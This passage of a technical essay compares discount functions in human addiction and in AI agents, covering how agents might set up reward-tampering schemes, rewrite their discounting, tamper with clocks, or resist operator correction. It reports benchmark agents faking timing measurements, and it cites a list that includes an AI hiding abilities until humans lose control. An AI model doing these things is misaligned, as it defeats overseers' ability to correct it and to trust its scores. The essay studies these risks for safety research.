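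Faced with the dose above, an agent with b = 0.6 and γ = 0.85 behaves much like the hyperbolic agent. While the dose is still in the future, its discounted loss is 1.57 times its discounted gain. When the dose becomes available, b reduces only the loss, so the ratio falls to 0.94 and the agent takes the dose (own calculation).

Gruber and Köszegi tested whether smokers look ahead at all by using the gap between when an American state enacts a cigarette tax increase and when it takes effect. Birth records from 1989 to 1996 showed how much new mothers smoked in each state and month. Smoking fell after a state enacted an increase but before the price rose. Cigarette sales rose over the same period, apparently because people were stocking up, so sales figures alone would have been misleading. The result is evidence that smokers, or at least new mothers, are not fully myopic. It does not support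 Becker and Murphy's model over the alternative, because smokers with b below 1 would also cut back in advance.

The evidence for broken plans is less direct. In one survey, 56 per cent of high-school seniors who smoked expected not to be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent had quit by then. Expectations had almost no predictive value among those who smoked more than a pack a day. After five years, 72 per cent of those who had expected to smoke were smoking, as were 74 per cent of those who had expected not to. About 54 per cent of serious attempts to quit failed within a week. Smokers also use penalties that a smoker with consistent preferences would not need, such as betting with friends that they will stop or, in one study, tearing up a dollar bill for each cigarette over their limit.

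Gruber and Köszegi concede that a consistent smoker who was unsure how hard quitting would be might also try repeatedly and fail, but they find it implausible that smokers would learn so slowly. The data in their tax study were too imprecise to estimate b, so the case against consistency rests on these observations and on laboratory experiments.

Changing the discount function has its clearest effect here. Setting b to 1 makes the agent consistent. With γ = 0.85 it then refuses the dose at every distance, but with γ = 0.7 it plans to take every dose and does so (own calculation).

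### A signal that learning cannot cancel

The neuroscientist A. David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), locates the fault in learning. His model starts from temporal-difference learning, in which an agent estimates the value of each situation and corrects the estimate after every step. The correction is proportional to a prediction error:

error = γ·[reward + value of the next situation] − value of the present situation.

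Once the estimates are right, the error is zero and learning stops. Many neuroscientists think brief bursts of dopamine carry this error signal in the brain. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the reward was expected. Redish therefore adds a drug signal D and sets the error to whichever is larger, the usual error plus D or D alone.

Because the second part of this rule keeps the error from falling below D, each dose raises the estimated value again. If the drug only added D to the usual error, the estimate would stop rising once the usual error reached −D, just as it would for a slightly larger reward. Redish's simulations used D = 0.025 and an ordinary drug reward of 1. With these values and a learning rate of 0.1, every four hundred doses would add at least 1 to the estimate (own calculation).

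No discount function fixes this. The discount factor γ appears only in the usual error, so the minimum error stays at D even when γ is 0 (own calculation). Redish's simulated agent discounts hyperbolically, but he writes that this is not the fundamental reason it gets trapped. He doubts that values in a real brain grow without limit. When he made the effect of dopamine shrink by 1 per cent with each dose, the values stayed finite and the agent behaved similarly.

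Others have since tested the model's predictions, and *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reviews the results. The model predicted two bursts of dopamine in an experienced user, one at the cue that announces the drug and one at the drug itself. Researchers found both, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. The model also predicted that a lever delivering cocaine would always gain value with use. But in an experiment with rats, a lever did not gain value when it delivered smaller doses than before.

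The 2004 model's third prediction was that blocking would not occur with drugs. In blocking, an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food causes no prediction error. In the model, drugs always cause an error, so the animal should learn about the tone as well. The first tests, however, found normal blocking with drugs. A later experiment found it in most rats given nicotine, but not in those that responded most strongly to the drug, although those rats showed normal blocking with food. The model may therefore describe a vulnerable minority rather than drug users in general.

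Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes. One person may discount the future steeply, another may wrongly believe that smoking is harmless, and a third may act from a habit that no longer depends on the outcome. Rats press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharine, but most choose saccharine when they can have either. Redish proposes that the two tests engage different decision systems, which value cocaine differently. If so, a single discount function cannot describe the whole animal. Ainslie (2008) objected to an earlier version of this account. He argued in *Vulnerabilities to addiction must have their impact through the common currency of discounted reward* that every such weakness has to work by changing how discounted rewards compare.

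### How steeply people with addictions discount

If steep discounting is an important cause of addiction, people with addictions should discount more steeply than others. *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011) combined 64 comparisons from 46 studies with about 56,000 participants. People with addictive behaviour discounted more steeply, but by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations. If the discount rates, suitably scaled, follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen person from the addicted groups would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control 54 per cent of the time (own calculation).

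Other analyses found larger differences. *Substance related disorders are associated with impaired valuation of delayed gratification* reports a moderate to large effect for every class of drug, and a stronger one in people who began using early. In *Delay Discounting in Established and Proposed Behavioral Addictions*, Weinsztok, Brassard and colleagues (2021) found a difference of 0.82 standard deviations for gambling disorder, which corresponds to 72 per cent on the same measure (own calculation). Gambling involves no drug, so drug damage cannot fully explain the link between addiction and discounting.

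These comparisons do not show what causes what. Steep discounting may lead to addiction, addiction may steepen discounting, or something else, such as poverty or stress, may cause both. In *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025) followed 1,668 young people in four European countries from age 14 to 22 to study whether steep discounting or smoking came first. Participants chose between smaller immediate payments and larger delayed ones, and the researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the choices.

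Steeper discounting came before smoking. A roughly 2.7-fold increase in κ was associated with a 7 per cent higher rate of moving from never smoking to occasional smoking. Smoking did not predict later changes in discounting, which counts against the idea that nicotine makes people impatient, at least at these ages.

Dali and colleagues report no effect of discounting on the move from occasional to daily smoking. However, their estimate for this step was a 9 per cent increase, which is slightly larger than their estimate for starting to smoke but too uncertain to rule out zero. The data therefore do not establish that discounting affects only starting to smoke, and not becoming dependent.

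There is less longer-term evidence on other addictions. *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* followed people for one year and found that steeper discounting very probably predicted more symptoms of substance use disorder, but the effect was small. Díaz-López, Lozano and colleagues (2026), who studied patients with substance use disorders in *Differential Contribution of Drug Classes to Impulsive Behaviors in Patients*, still call for longitudinal studies to clarify the causes.

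The most direct test is to change how people discount and see whether they use fewer drugs. *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026) reviews one method, which is to have people imagine specific events in their own future. According to Redish, experiments of this kind have reduced both discounting and drug use, but it is unclear whether the change in discounting caused the drop in use. Imagining the future may instead shift control from habit to planning. It may also make people look more patient by improving their forecasts of later rewards, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model.

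### Artificial agents with a drug

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) studies addiction in the game Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed gives a reward and makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a drug that gives k times the reward of a seed but makes the snake u cells longer, which makes it harder to steer.

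They define addictive behaviour as the compulsive pursuit of short-term reward against the aim of maximising long-term reward. In their formal version, the drug leaves the snake in a worse position than the alternative, but the agent still values taking it more highly. On an n × n grid with a snake that starts L₀ cells long, they derive a sufficient condition:

(k−1)/γ > n² − L₀.

The left-hand side is the extra immediate reward from the drug, measured in seeds and divided by γ. The right-hand side is the number of free cells at the start, which is the most seeds the snake could eat. If the inequality holds, the extra reward outweighs any later loss. A second condition, k < u, ensures that filling the grid with drugs yields less reward than filling it with seeds.

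The experiment used an 8 × 8 grid, a starting length of 4 and γ = 0.9. Behzadan and colleagues state that their strongest drug, with k = 6 and u = 8, meets both conditions. It fails the first, because the left-hand side, (6−1)/0.9, is about 5.6 and the right-hand side is 60. To meet it, k would have to exceed 55. Since u must be larger than k, a single drug would fill almost the whole grid (own calculation).

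The condition is so demanding because it counts distant seeds at full value. At γ = 0.9, eating a seed at every step forever would be worth only ten seeds, so any drug with k above 10 would be worth taking. If the snake needs about five steps to reach each seed, its future is worth about 1.6 seeds, and a drug with k = 6 is worth taking even if it ends the game at once (own calculation). The strongest drug could therefore be worth taking for an agent with this γ, but not for the reason given.

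Behzadan and colleagues trained Q-learning agents 20 times in each setting. Agents with an inactive drug, which gave neither reward nor extra length, kept improving. With either active drug, agents settled at lower scores and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, although the difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that these agents may have got stuck in a mediocre strategy, which more exploration would fix. Because the active drugs also made the game harder by lengthening the snake, and all agents had the same γ, the experiment does not show that impatience caused the lower scores.

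In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (July 2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to show behaviour resembling seven psychological disorders, changing a single setting to produce each one. The study varied the drug and the discount factor, γ, separately. For addiction, the agent received a bonus whenever it stood on a drug tile, and the bonus never wore off. For impulsivity, Prasad lowered γ in a corridor with a near reward of 0.5 and a far reward of 1.

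Bonuses below about 0.05 had almost no effect. Above that, agents began to give up the goal for the drug, and at the largest bonus they spent 76 per cent of their time on the tile. A similar experiment with three-dimensional images produced the same pattern. In the corridor, agents should switch to the near reward when γ falls below about 0.89, which corresponds to a gap of about six steps between the rewards (own calculation). At the two lowest values of γ, they chose the near reward at least 94 per cent of the time. The measure was noisy, since ordinary agents also chose the near reward 46 per cent of the time.

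Prasad then trained the most severely affected agents further under normal conditions. Without the bonus, the addicted agents stopped visiting the drug tile. When Prasad restored the impulsive agents' normal γ, they still never chose the far reward. They kept collecting the near one, so they never got the experience needed to correct their estimates. An agent with an accurate model of its environment would have switched to the far reward immediately. For a learning agent, restoring the discount function may not be enough to undo what it learned under the altered one.

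The drug tile in this study also has no delayed penalty. It repeatedly offers a small reward in place of a goal that gives its reward once. If an episode never ended, a bonus of 0.05 per step would be worth 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and 5 at γ = 0.99, so only the more patient agent would prefer the drug to a goal worth 1 (own calculation). This makes the tile closer to permanent corruption than to a temporary high. Impatience protected agents in another of Prasad's tests. Agents with a setting meant to resemble mania often died in lava, but none did when they also had a low γ, because reaching the lava took several committed steps.

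Prasad describes the results as computational analogies, which nobody has checked against the behaviour of people or animals.

### Whether an optimal agent can be an addict

A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 that takes the ten-step high follows the best policy under its own discount weights. A designer who cares about the long run and uses γ = 0.999 would value the same high at 0.01 and honest work at 0.5 (own calculation). The designer has good reason to call the agent's choice a failure, but it is less clear that the agent is addicted.

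Under Behzadan and colleagues' formal definition, the agent with the ten-step high would be addicted, but the definition also covers many sensible choices. Suppose one action gives 10 now and leaves a future worth 5, while another gives 1 now and leaves a future worth 6. An agent that prefers the first action meets the definition because it accepts a worse future, even though that action is better overall at every γ (own calculation). Becker and Murphy's definition would not count the ten-step high as addiction, because it requires that use today increases use later, but it does cover harmless habits such as jogging.

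Redish borrows a more useful distinction from Jerome Wakefield, who described mental disorder as harmful dysfunction. Dysfunction means a system isn't working as intended, while harm depends on what other people want to change. In the geometric agent, the part that maximises discounted reward works correctly, and the fault is in the number its designer gave it. The hyperbolic agent fails to carry out its own plans, and Redish's simulated drug user has estimates that no experience can correct. Both go wrong by their own standards, so the comparison with addiction is much closer.

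An operator could tell these agents apart by offering, well in advance, to lock the source away. The geometric agent would refuse, because access to the high raises its discounted average from 0.5 to 0.65. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent that expected to give in would give up some reward to have the lock. A naive one would see no need for the lock but would later take the high. In an agent like Redish's, the estimated value of the drug would keep rising while the reward it received stayed the same (own calculation).

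The difference also affects how easily an operator can correct the agent. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent has a reason to accept a change that binds its later selves. The geometric agent has a reason to resist such a change, because a higher γ would make it turn down the high and so lose almost a quarter of the value it expects under its current γ (own calculation).

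## Whether one discount function can guard against both

To guard against both slow schemes and temporary highs, a designer needs a discount function that makes the agent neither too patient nor too impatient.

### The range of safe discount factors

Suppose an agent can get both offers. The scheme pays nothing for n steps and 1 per step afterwards. The high pays 1 per step for K steps and nothing afterwards. Honest work pays r throughout. A geometric agent refuses the scheme if γⁿ ≤ r and the high if γᴷ ≥ 1 − r, so it refuses both if

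(1−r)^(1/K) ≤ γ ≤ r^(1/n).

When r = 1/2, the safe range is the one that keeps the agent's effective horizon between K and n steps. For K = 10 and n = 50, it runs from 0.933 to 0.986. The table gives the range for other values (own calculation).

| Length of high K, setup time n | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 10, n = 500 | 0.990–0.995 | 0.933–0.9986 | 0.794–0.9998 |
| K = 10, n = 50 | none | 0.933–0.986 | 0.794–0.998 |
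| K = 100, n = 50 | none | none | 0.977–0.998 |
| K = 1,000, n = 50 | none | none | 0.9977–0.9979 |

A safe γ exists only if the scheme is slow enough compared with the high. Taking logarithms gives the condition

n/K ≥ ln(1/r)/ln(1/(1−r)).

The right-hand side is about 22 at r = 0.1, 1 at r = 0.5 and 0.05 at r = 0.9. An agent that earns high reward from honest work can therefore resist much quicker schemes and much longer periods of corrupted reward.

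At r = 1/2, no other discount function can make the agent refuse both offers if n is smaller than K. The scheme then starts giving reward before the high stops, so at every step at least one of them gives a reward of 1, and during the overlap both do. If the agent gives any weight to the overlap, the discounted averages of the two offers add up to more than 1, so at least one exceeds 1/2 (own calculation).

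If there are several schemes and several highs, the fastest scheme and the longest high set the limits. An agent may also be able to enjoy the high while it prepares the scheme. With K = 10 and n = 50, it would then receive 1 for ten steps, 0 for forty, and 1 from then on. At r = 1/2, requiring the agent to refuse this combination too narrows the safe range of discount factors to 0.942–0.974. If the scheme took 40 steps instead of 50, every geometric agent would accept the combination (own calculation).

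### An agent that becomes more patient

A quadratic agent enters the safe range as it ages and later leaves it. With r = 1/2, K = 10 and n = 50, it refuses a one-time offer of the high from age 10 and a one-time offer of the scheme until age 50, so it refuses both only between ages 10 and 50. Raising r to 0.9 extends this period to ages 2 to 450 (own calculation).

If the scheme stays available, the agent can choose the age s at which to start. Starting at s means giving up honest reward on all the weight from s onwards, which is worth r/s, in return for the maximum reward on the weight from s+n onwards, which is worth 1/(s+n). The gain, 1/(s+n) − r/s, is largest at

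s = n·√r/(1−√r).

For r = 1/2, this is about 2.4n, which gives a starting age of 2,414 for the 1,000-step setup in the earlier example and 121 for a 50-step scheme (own calculation).

The agent would accept a one-time offer at any age above 50, but if it can choose when to start, it waits until 121. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) gives a rule for such decisions, which is that an agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates are equal. The quadratic agent's gain from starting the scheme, measured in present reward, is zero at age 50. At age 60, the gain is growing by about 11 per cent per step, while the agent's discount rate is about 3 per cent. By age 121, both rates are about 1.65 per cent (own calculation).

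Raising the power β only delays the scheme. At r = 1/2, a power discounter starts it at about age 1.7n with β = 1.5 and about 3.8n with β = 3. More generally, a discount function meets Hutter's condition for learning in ergodic environments if the ratio of successive weights approaches 1. The tail weight at any fixed n then also approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds any r below 1. Such a discount function keeps a Bayes-optimal agent from getting stuck on a worse slot machine, but it also makes the agent accept any slow scheme with a finite setup time if the offer comes late enough (own calculation).

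### A limit on every time-consistent agent

No other time-consistent discount function can succeed where the geometric ones fail if the agent has to resist both offers at every age.

Recall that Γ(k) is the total weight of all rewards from age k onwards. To refuse the scheme at every age, the agent needs Γ to shrink to at most r times its size every n steps. After nK steps, at most a share rᴷ is left. To refuse the high at every age, it needs Γ to keep at least 1−r of its size every K steps, so after the same nK steps, at least (1−r)ⁿ must be left. Both are possible only if

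(1−r)ⁿ ≤ rᴷ,

which is the condition for a safe geometric γ to exist. With r = 1/2, n = 50 and K = 100, for example, the remaining weight after 5,000 steps would have to be at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and at least 2⁻⁵⁰ of its original size (own calculation).

The result also holds if the offers stay open. If a time-consistent agent would at some age prefer starting the scheme to never starting it, it plans to start at some point and keeps to that plan. The same is true of the high. Only a time-inconsistent agent can do better than this limit.

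### A heavy tail that refuses both

In one example, an agent in continuous time discounts hyperbolically with κ = 2 and β = 1.25, so its tail weight after a delay of x is (1+2x)^(−1/4). Honest work gives a reward of r = 0.8, the scheme takes n = 1 unit of time to set up, and the high lasts K = 100 units.

The tail weight is 0.76 after 1 unit and 0.27 after 100, so the scheme is worth 0.76 and the high 0.73, and the agent chooses honest work over both. No geometric agent can do this, because it would need a γ of at most 0.8 to refuse the scheme and at least 0.984 to refuse the high. The hyperbolic agent can refuse both because its weights fall steeply at first and slowly afterwards, which puts almost a quarter of its weight within the first unit of time and still leaves more than a quarter beyond the hundredth (own calculation).

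However, the agent does want to start the scheme later. The table shows how its present self values different starting times (own calculation).

| When the scheme starts | Discounted average reward |
|---|---|
| Now | 0.760 |
| In 0.19 units | 0.800 |
| In 1 unit | 0.861 |
| In 4.6 units | 0.887 |
| In 20 units | 0.874 |
| Never | 0.800 |

At every moment, the agent's best plan is to work honestly for another 4.6 units of time and then start corrupting its reward. When that time comes, it again prefers to wait 4.6 units, so it never starts, and it behaves well only because it keeps procrastinating.

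This agent acts the same way whether or not it predicts its own later choices. The sophisticated hyperbolic agent described earlier started its scheme because it preferred starting immediately to never starting. This agent always prefers any delay to starting immediately, so it never starts, whatever it expects its later selves to do.

The agent no longer holds back once it can bind its later selves to the scheme. It could set a program to begin the setup in 4.6 units, or hand the job to another system with instructions to ignore any cancellation. The present self would give up as much as 0.087 of its average reward for such a commitment. The later self would want to cancel, so the commitment has to be hard to undo, but only for the first 28 per cent of the setup. After that, finishing the scheme is worth more than returning permanently to honest work (own calculation).

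### Would the agent rewrite its discount function?

Rewriting the discount function binds later selves more thoroughly, because it removes their wish to undo the commitment. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent with weights 1/(1+t), where t is the delay. It can change them to 1/(1+t+m), where m is the time since the change. At the moment of the change m is 0, so the weights are the same as before. A hundred steps later, a reward ten steps ahead is worth 0.91 of an immediate one, compared with 0.09 without the change.

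In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) likewise expects a perfect self-modifier to fix its hyperbolic discount curve to one date, so that its discounting flattens over the rest of its life. The heavy-tailed agent would then start its scheme 4.6 units after rewriting itself. It would in effect have become a power discounter, and would accept slower and slower schemes as it aged (own calculation).

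The argument that a capable agent will do this needs four premises:

1. The agent's discount weights are inconsistent.
2. It foresees that its later selves will depart from its plan.
3. It judges changes to itself by its present weights.
4. It is able to rewrite its discount function, and the benefit exceeds the cost.

If all four hold, the agent does better by its present weights if it fixes them to the present date.

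An agent's choices can look hyperbolic even if its weights are consistent. Sozou's agent and Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent with poor forecasts are examples, and neither wants to bind its later selves. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proves that a geometric agent, whose γ is constant, also will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting. These exceptions don't help a designer who wants to beat the limit on consistent agents, because only inconsistent discount functions can beat it.

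The second premise fails for a naive agent, but a capable agent could learn from its record of broken plans.

Whether an agent judges changes by its present weights depends on its design. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes three types. A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. Ignorant and realistic agents both use their present utility function, but only realistic agents foresee the effects of modifying themselves. The argument applies only to realistic agents. A hedonistic agent might instead choose new weights just because they raise its future score.

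Miller and Yampolskiy say that, by definition, an agent objects to its later self's different trade-offs, because if it found them acceptable, they would already be its preferences. Their argument assumes that the present self has no reason to defer to later ones. abramdemski describes the opposite solution, where the present self accepts its future preferences and the agent settles into steady, steep discounting. He suspects that any discount factor could be a stable outcome, but he offers this as a hypothesis about people and cites no experiment that tests it.

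A compromise between the selves is also possible. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) proposes "historical discounting", which averages the preferences of past and present selves and gives older ones less and less influence, so the first self affects the decision but doesn't control it. This might not stop the heavy-tailed agent from starting its scheme. When the first self's starting date arrives, the scheme is worth 0.96 under the old weights and 0.76 under the restarted ones. Under any average that gives the old weights more than about 20 per cent of the influence, starting is worth more than never starting (own calculation).

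As for ability and cost, Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a human's, might leave its inconsistent weights alone, at least at first:

- Its creators may have prevented the change.
- It may dislike being modified.
- It may have other ways to bind its later selves.
- It may hide its ability to change until humans no longer control it.
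- It may have something more urgent to do. In their extreme example, even a few nanoseconds' delay would put some resources permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding.
- It may lack a reliable measure of elapsed time.

Several of these offer little protection. An agent that commits itself by other means still carries out the scheme, and one that is hiding or busy only delays the change. A block imposed by the creators or the agent's own dislike of modification could work, but neither depends on the shape of the discount function.

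An agent that makes mistakes also has reason to be careful about editing itself, since Tětek and colleagues found that such edits can do growing damage. But their analysis covers only geometric discounting and assumes that making an edit has no direct downside, so it does not show whether an inconsistent agent would find the risk worth taking.

An agent that rewrites its own discount function does not always become more patient. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Against Discount Rates* (2008) imagines an agent that gives full weight to the next year, half weight to the years after that up to the hundredth, and none to anything later. The agent would always want to fix the start of this schedule at the current date, rather than let it move forward with time. If it did so, then a century later it would give no weight to anything still to come.

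For a simpler case, take r = 1/2, K = 10, n = 50 and an agent that counts only the next 60 steps. It refuses both offers now but always plans to take the high in the last ten steps of its window. The window moves forward with each step, so the agent keeps putting off the high. If it rewrites itself to keep the end of the window in place, it works for 50 steps and then takes the high (own calculation). The rewrite also ended the heavy-tailed agent's delay, though that agent was putting off the scheme.

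### Time travel

A geometric agent has no reason to rewrite its discount weights, but steep discounting can give it a reason to pursue time travel. Yudkowsky reports an argument by Carl Shulman that an AI with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year would have an almost unlimited incentive to spend its resources this way, because earlier dates would count for more. At that rate, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from burning at the stake in 1600 would have been worth burning about 1.2 billion people in 2008.

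Suppose an agent weights a reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ = 0.95. A reward at step 0 counts about 1,000 times as much as one at step 135. From step 135 onwards, the agent therefore values a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning to step 0 and collecting a reward there more than the same reward now. The chance needed falls by a factor of ten every 45 steps. With γ = 0.5, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough after ten steps. Lowering γ shortens the horizon, which protects against slow schemes but makes time travel attractive sooner (own calculation).

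The incentive grows more slowly under quadratic discounting. At age 1,000, a quadratic agent would need about a one in 500,000 chance of returning to age 1, while a geometric agent with γ = 0.95 would need only about one in 10²² (own calculation). Both agents are time consistent, but the consistency theorem applies only to the relative weights of future rewards and doesn't limit the weight of past ones.

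One possible repair uses corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it. Operators would regularly change the agent's discount weights so that past dates count for nothing, or count for less the further back they are. They would also credit the agent with enough utility to offset what it loses, so that it has no reason to resist the change. Even then, the agent could build other agents to research time travel and return to the present with extra resources, since the present would still count more than the future. A cap on the utility available at any one moment would reduce this incentive, and rewards between 0 and 1 already impose such a cap.

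Under these weights, the importance of the start grows without limit as the agent ages, so only assigning time travel a probability of exactly zero permanently removes the incentive. Time travel may well be impossible, but the kind of evidence offered against it only lowers the probability. For example, one commenter on Yudkowsky's post cites a financial argument that if time travel were possible, traders would have driven interest rates to zero.

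### A clock the agent can change

If an agent's discount weights depend on a clock that it can reset, it can change those weights by resetting the clock. What it gains depends on how it uses the clock in its calculations.

Suppose first that the agent judges everything by its present discount weights, and that the clock only determines which weights its later selves will use. A geometric agent then gains nothing by changing the clock. A power discounter has a reason to protect the clock, because a wrong reading can disrupt its plans, as in the earlier example of a restarted agent.

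An operator could try to exploit this dependence. In the example with r = 1/2, K = 10 and n = 50, resetting a quadratic agent's clock to 10 whenever it reaches 50 would keep the agent in the period when it refuses both one-time offers, and the agent would never reach age 121, when it plans to start the scheme. But just before a reset, the agent would give up as much as 0.08 of its average reward to prevent the reset and carry out its plan (own calculation).

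If each reward is weighted by the clock reading when it arrives, the agent gains by stopping the clock. Stopping it also removes the impatience that was supposed to keep the agent from tampering with its reward. With γ = 0.95, an honest reward of 0.5 per step forever is normally worth 10, but if the clock stands still for the next 1,000 steps, the rewards from those steps alone are worth 500. Delayed rewards also lose no value while the clock is stopped, so a 50-step tampering scheme makes up for the reward lost to it within 100 steps (own calculation).

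An agent that discounts by its own processing steps may even get around its discounting without tampering with the clock. It could have itself suspended while an automatic process completes most of the setup. A scheme that takes 50 steps of ordinary time might then take 5 of the agent's own steps, which raises the scheme's value at γ = 0.95 from 0.08 to 0.77 (own calculation). Miller and Yampolskiy describe a more exotic version, in which an agent whose preferences depend on elapsed time could travel at close to the speed of light, or stay near a black hole, to change how much time passes for it. An earlier self that wanted to bind this agent would have to plan for such countermeasures.

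AI agents already tamper with clocks when their score depends on one. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) had agents write fast programs for graphics processors. In 134 submissions (3.3 per cent), the agents replaced the functions that measured running time to make their programs appear faster than they were. In another 100, they moved work to where the timer did not record it. The researchers' checks flagged 14.5 per cent of all submissions for some form of reward hacking. The checks detected replaced timing functions by comparing the functions' memory addresses before and after each run.

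The clock in this study measured performance and was unrelated to discounting. The agents changed it because a shorter time directly improved their score. The study is therefore closest to the case where a reward's weight depends on the clock reading when the reward arrives, because the agent also gains directly from a false reading in that case. It is not evidence that an agent would alter a clock that affects only how patient its later selves are.

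### When the designer does not know n and K

No γ is safe without a lower limit on the time the agent needs to set up a scheme and an upper limit on how long a high could last. At r = 1/2, for example, an agent with an effective horizon of 17 steps accepts any scheme that takes fewer than 17 steps to set up and any high that lasts more than 17.

Suppose the designer thinks that n lies somewhere between 10 and 1,000 steps and K between 1 and 100, independently and with equal probability for each tenfold range. For horizons between 10 and 100 steps, lengthening the horizon raises the agent's chance of accepting the scheme and lowers its chance of accepting the high by the same amount. The chance that it accepts at least one of them is lowest, at 44 per cent, with a horizon of about 32 steps (γ = 0.978), where it accepts each with a probability of 25 per cent. If honest work earned a reward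 of 0.9 instead of 0.5, an agent with γ = 0.989 would refuse every offer in these ranges (own calculation).

The agent's abilities also affect n and K. An agent that gets better at breaking into systems needs less time to prepare a scheme, and one that gets better at hiding can make a high last longer. With r = 1/2, K = 10 and n = 50, the safe range is empty once the agent works more than five times as fast, even if its highs get no longer (own calculation). A γ that was safe when the designer tested the agent may therefore stop being safe later.

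## Protection that does not depend on the discount function

MONA kept the discount factor at 0 and relied on an overseer for foresight. Other methods leave the agent's horizon unchanged and alter what the agent optimises, so that corrupted reward is less attractive regardless of when it arrives.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

An ordinary agent predicts the rewards it will receive, including those from a reward function that it has rewritten. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an alternative that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with the reward function it has now. Its value at time k is

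V(k) = d(k,k)·Rₖ(s(k)) + d(k,k+1)·Rₖ(s(k+1)) + …

where s(t) is the state of the world at time t and Rₖ is the reward function at time k. Later reward functions do not appear in this sum. Replacing the function with one that always returns the maximum therefore adds nothing to the score, however patient the agent is.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead. It has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip either setting by standing on a particular tile. A user in the agent's path corrects both settings if the agent walks past.

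An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its present reward function has no reason to do that, but its behaviour depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it takes into account that a correction would change those actions, like the sophisticated agents described earlier, it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though its present function would guide all its later actions, like the naive agents, it walks past the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds, as the designers want.

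Both agents can be time inconsistent because corrections change their reward function, not because of discounting. An agent may push a rock into the goal area, then push it out again after a correction. At γ = 0.95, leaving the rock there forever is worth +20 before the correction and −20 after it. Changing γ changes the size of both values but not their signs (own calculation). A time-consistent discount function keeps an agent to its plans only if its reward function also stays the same.

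The discount factor still affects whether the agent that foresees the correction avoids the user. Suppose its present function scores the corrected behaviour at half of what it could earn uncorrected, and avoiding the user takes m extra steps without reward. Avoiding the user is then a slow scheme with a setup time of m, and the agent does it if γᵐ is above 1/2. It takes up to 13 extra steps to avoid the user at γ = 0.95 and up to 68 at γ = 0.99. In the rocks example, however, it would avoid the user at every γ above 0, because its present function gives the corrected behaviour no positive value (own calculation).

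Whatever the discount weights, the agent that ignores the correction has no incentive to influence its reward function, provided the function scores only the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues note that the second condition fails if others can read the function, since the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The main weakness of this design is that the agent also does nothing to protect a correct reward function from accidents.

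The method also does not stop an agent from feeding false information to an unchanged reward function. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Hibbard proposed scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera image, because an agent that put up the pictures itself knows the diamonds are not real. This only works if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. One version of the agent's model might record 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then favour the opposite behaviour, which is another way for an agent to become time inconsistent without any change in its discount weights.

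*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about what its designers value, and forbids it from taking actions that would distort this evidence. Suppose a chess program assigns a 50% probability to a position counting as a win. If it predicts that an altered sensor would certainly report a win, the two probabilities differ, and the rule forbids the alteration. The agent applies this rule before it compares the values of its actions, so neither the size nor the timing of the reward can override it. But the proof covers only an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, so discounting plays no role in it. It also requires a designer to give the agent beliefs about reward and value that agree whenever the sensor has not been tampered with, and how to do this reliably is an open question.

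### A learner that screens its experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging by present values into a working algorithm. The agent learns from stored experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. When a reward differs noticeably from the agent's prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, for 5,000 steps each in the standard grid-world settings. It then simulates both copies for 30 steps and scores them with its present reward predictions and value estimates. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience and restarts the episode.

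The researchers tested this in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks.

| Environment | Intended task | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell pays 5 each time, but using it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without using a forbidden shortcut | The shortcut carries no penalty when the supervisor is away, which is half the time |
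| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes as they dry out | A bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Collect diamonds and leave rocks | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps pays 50 |
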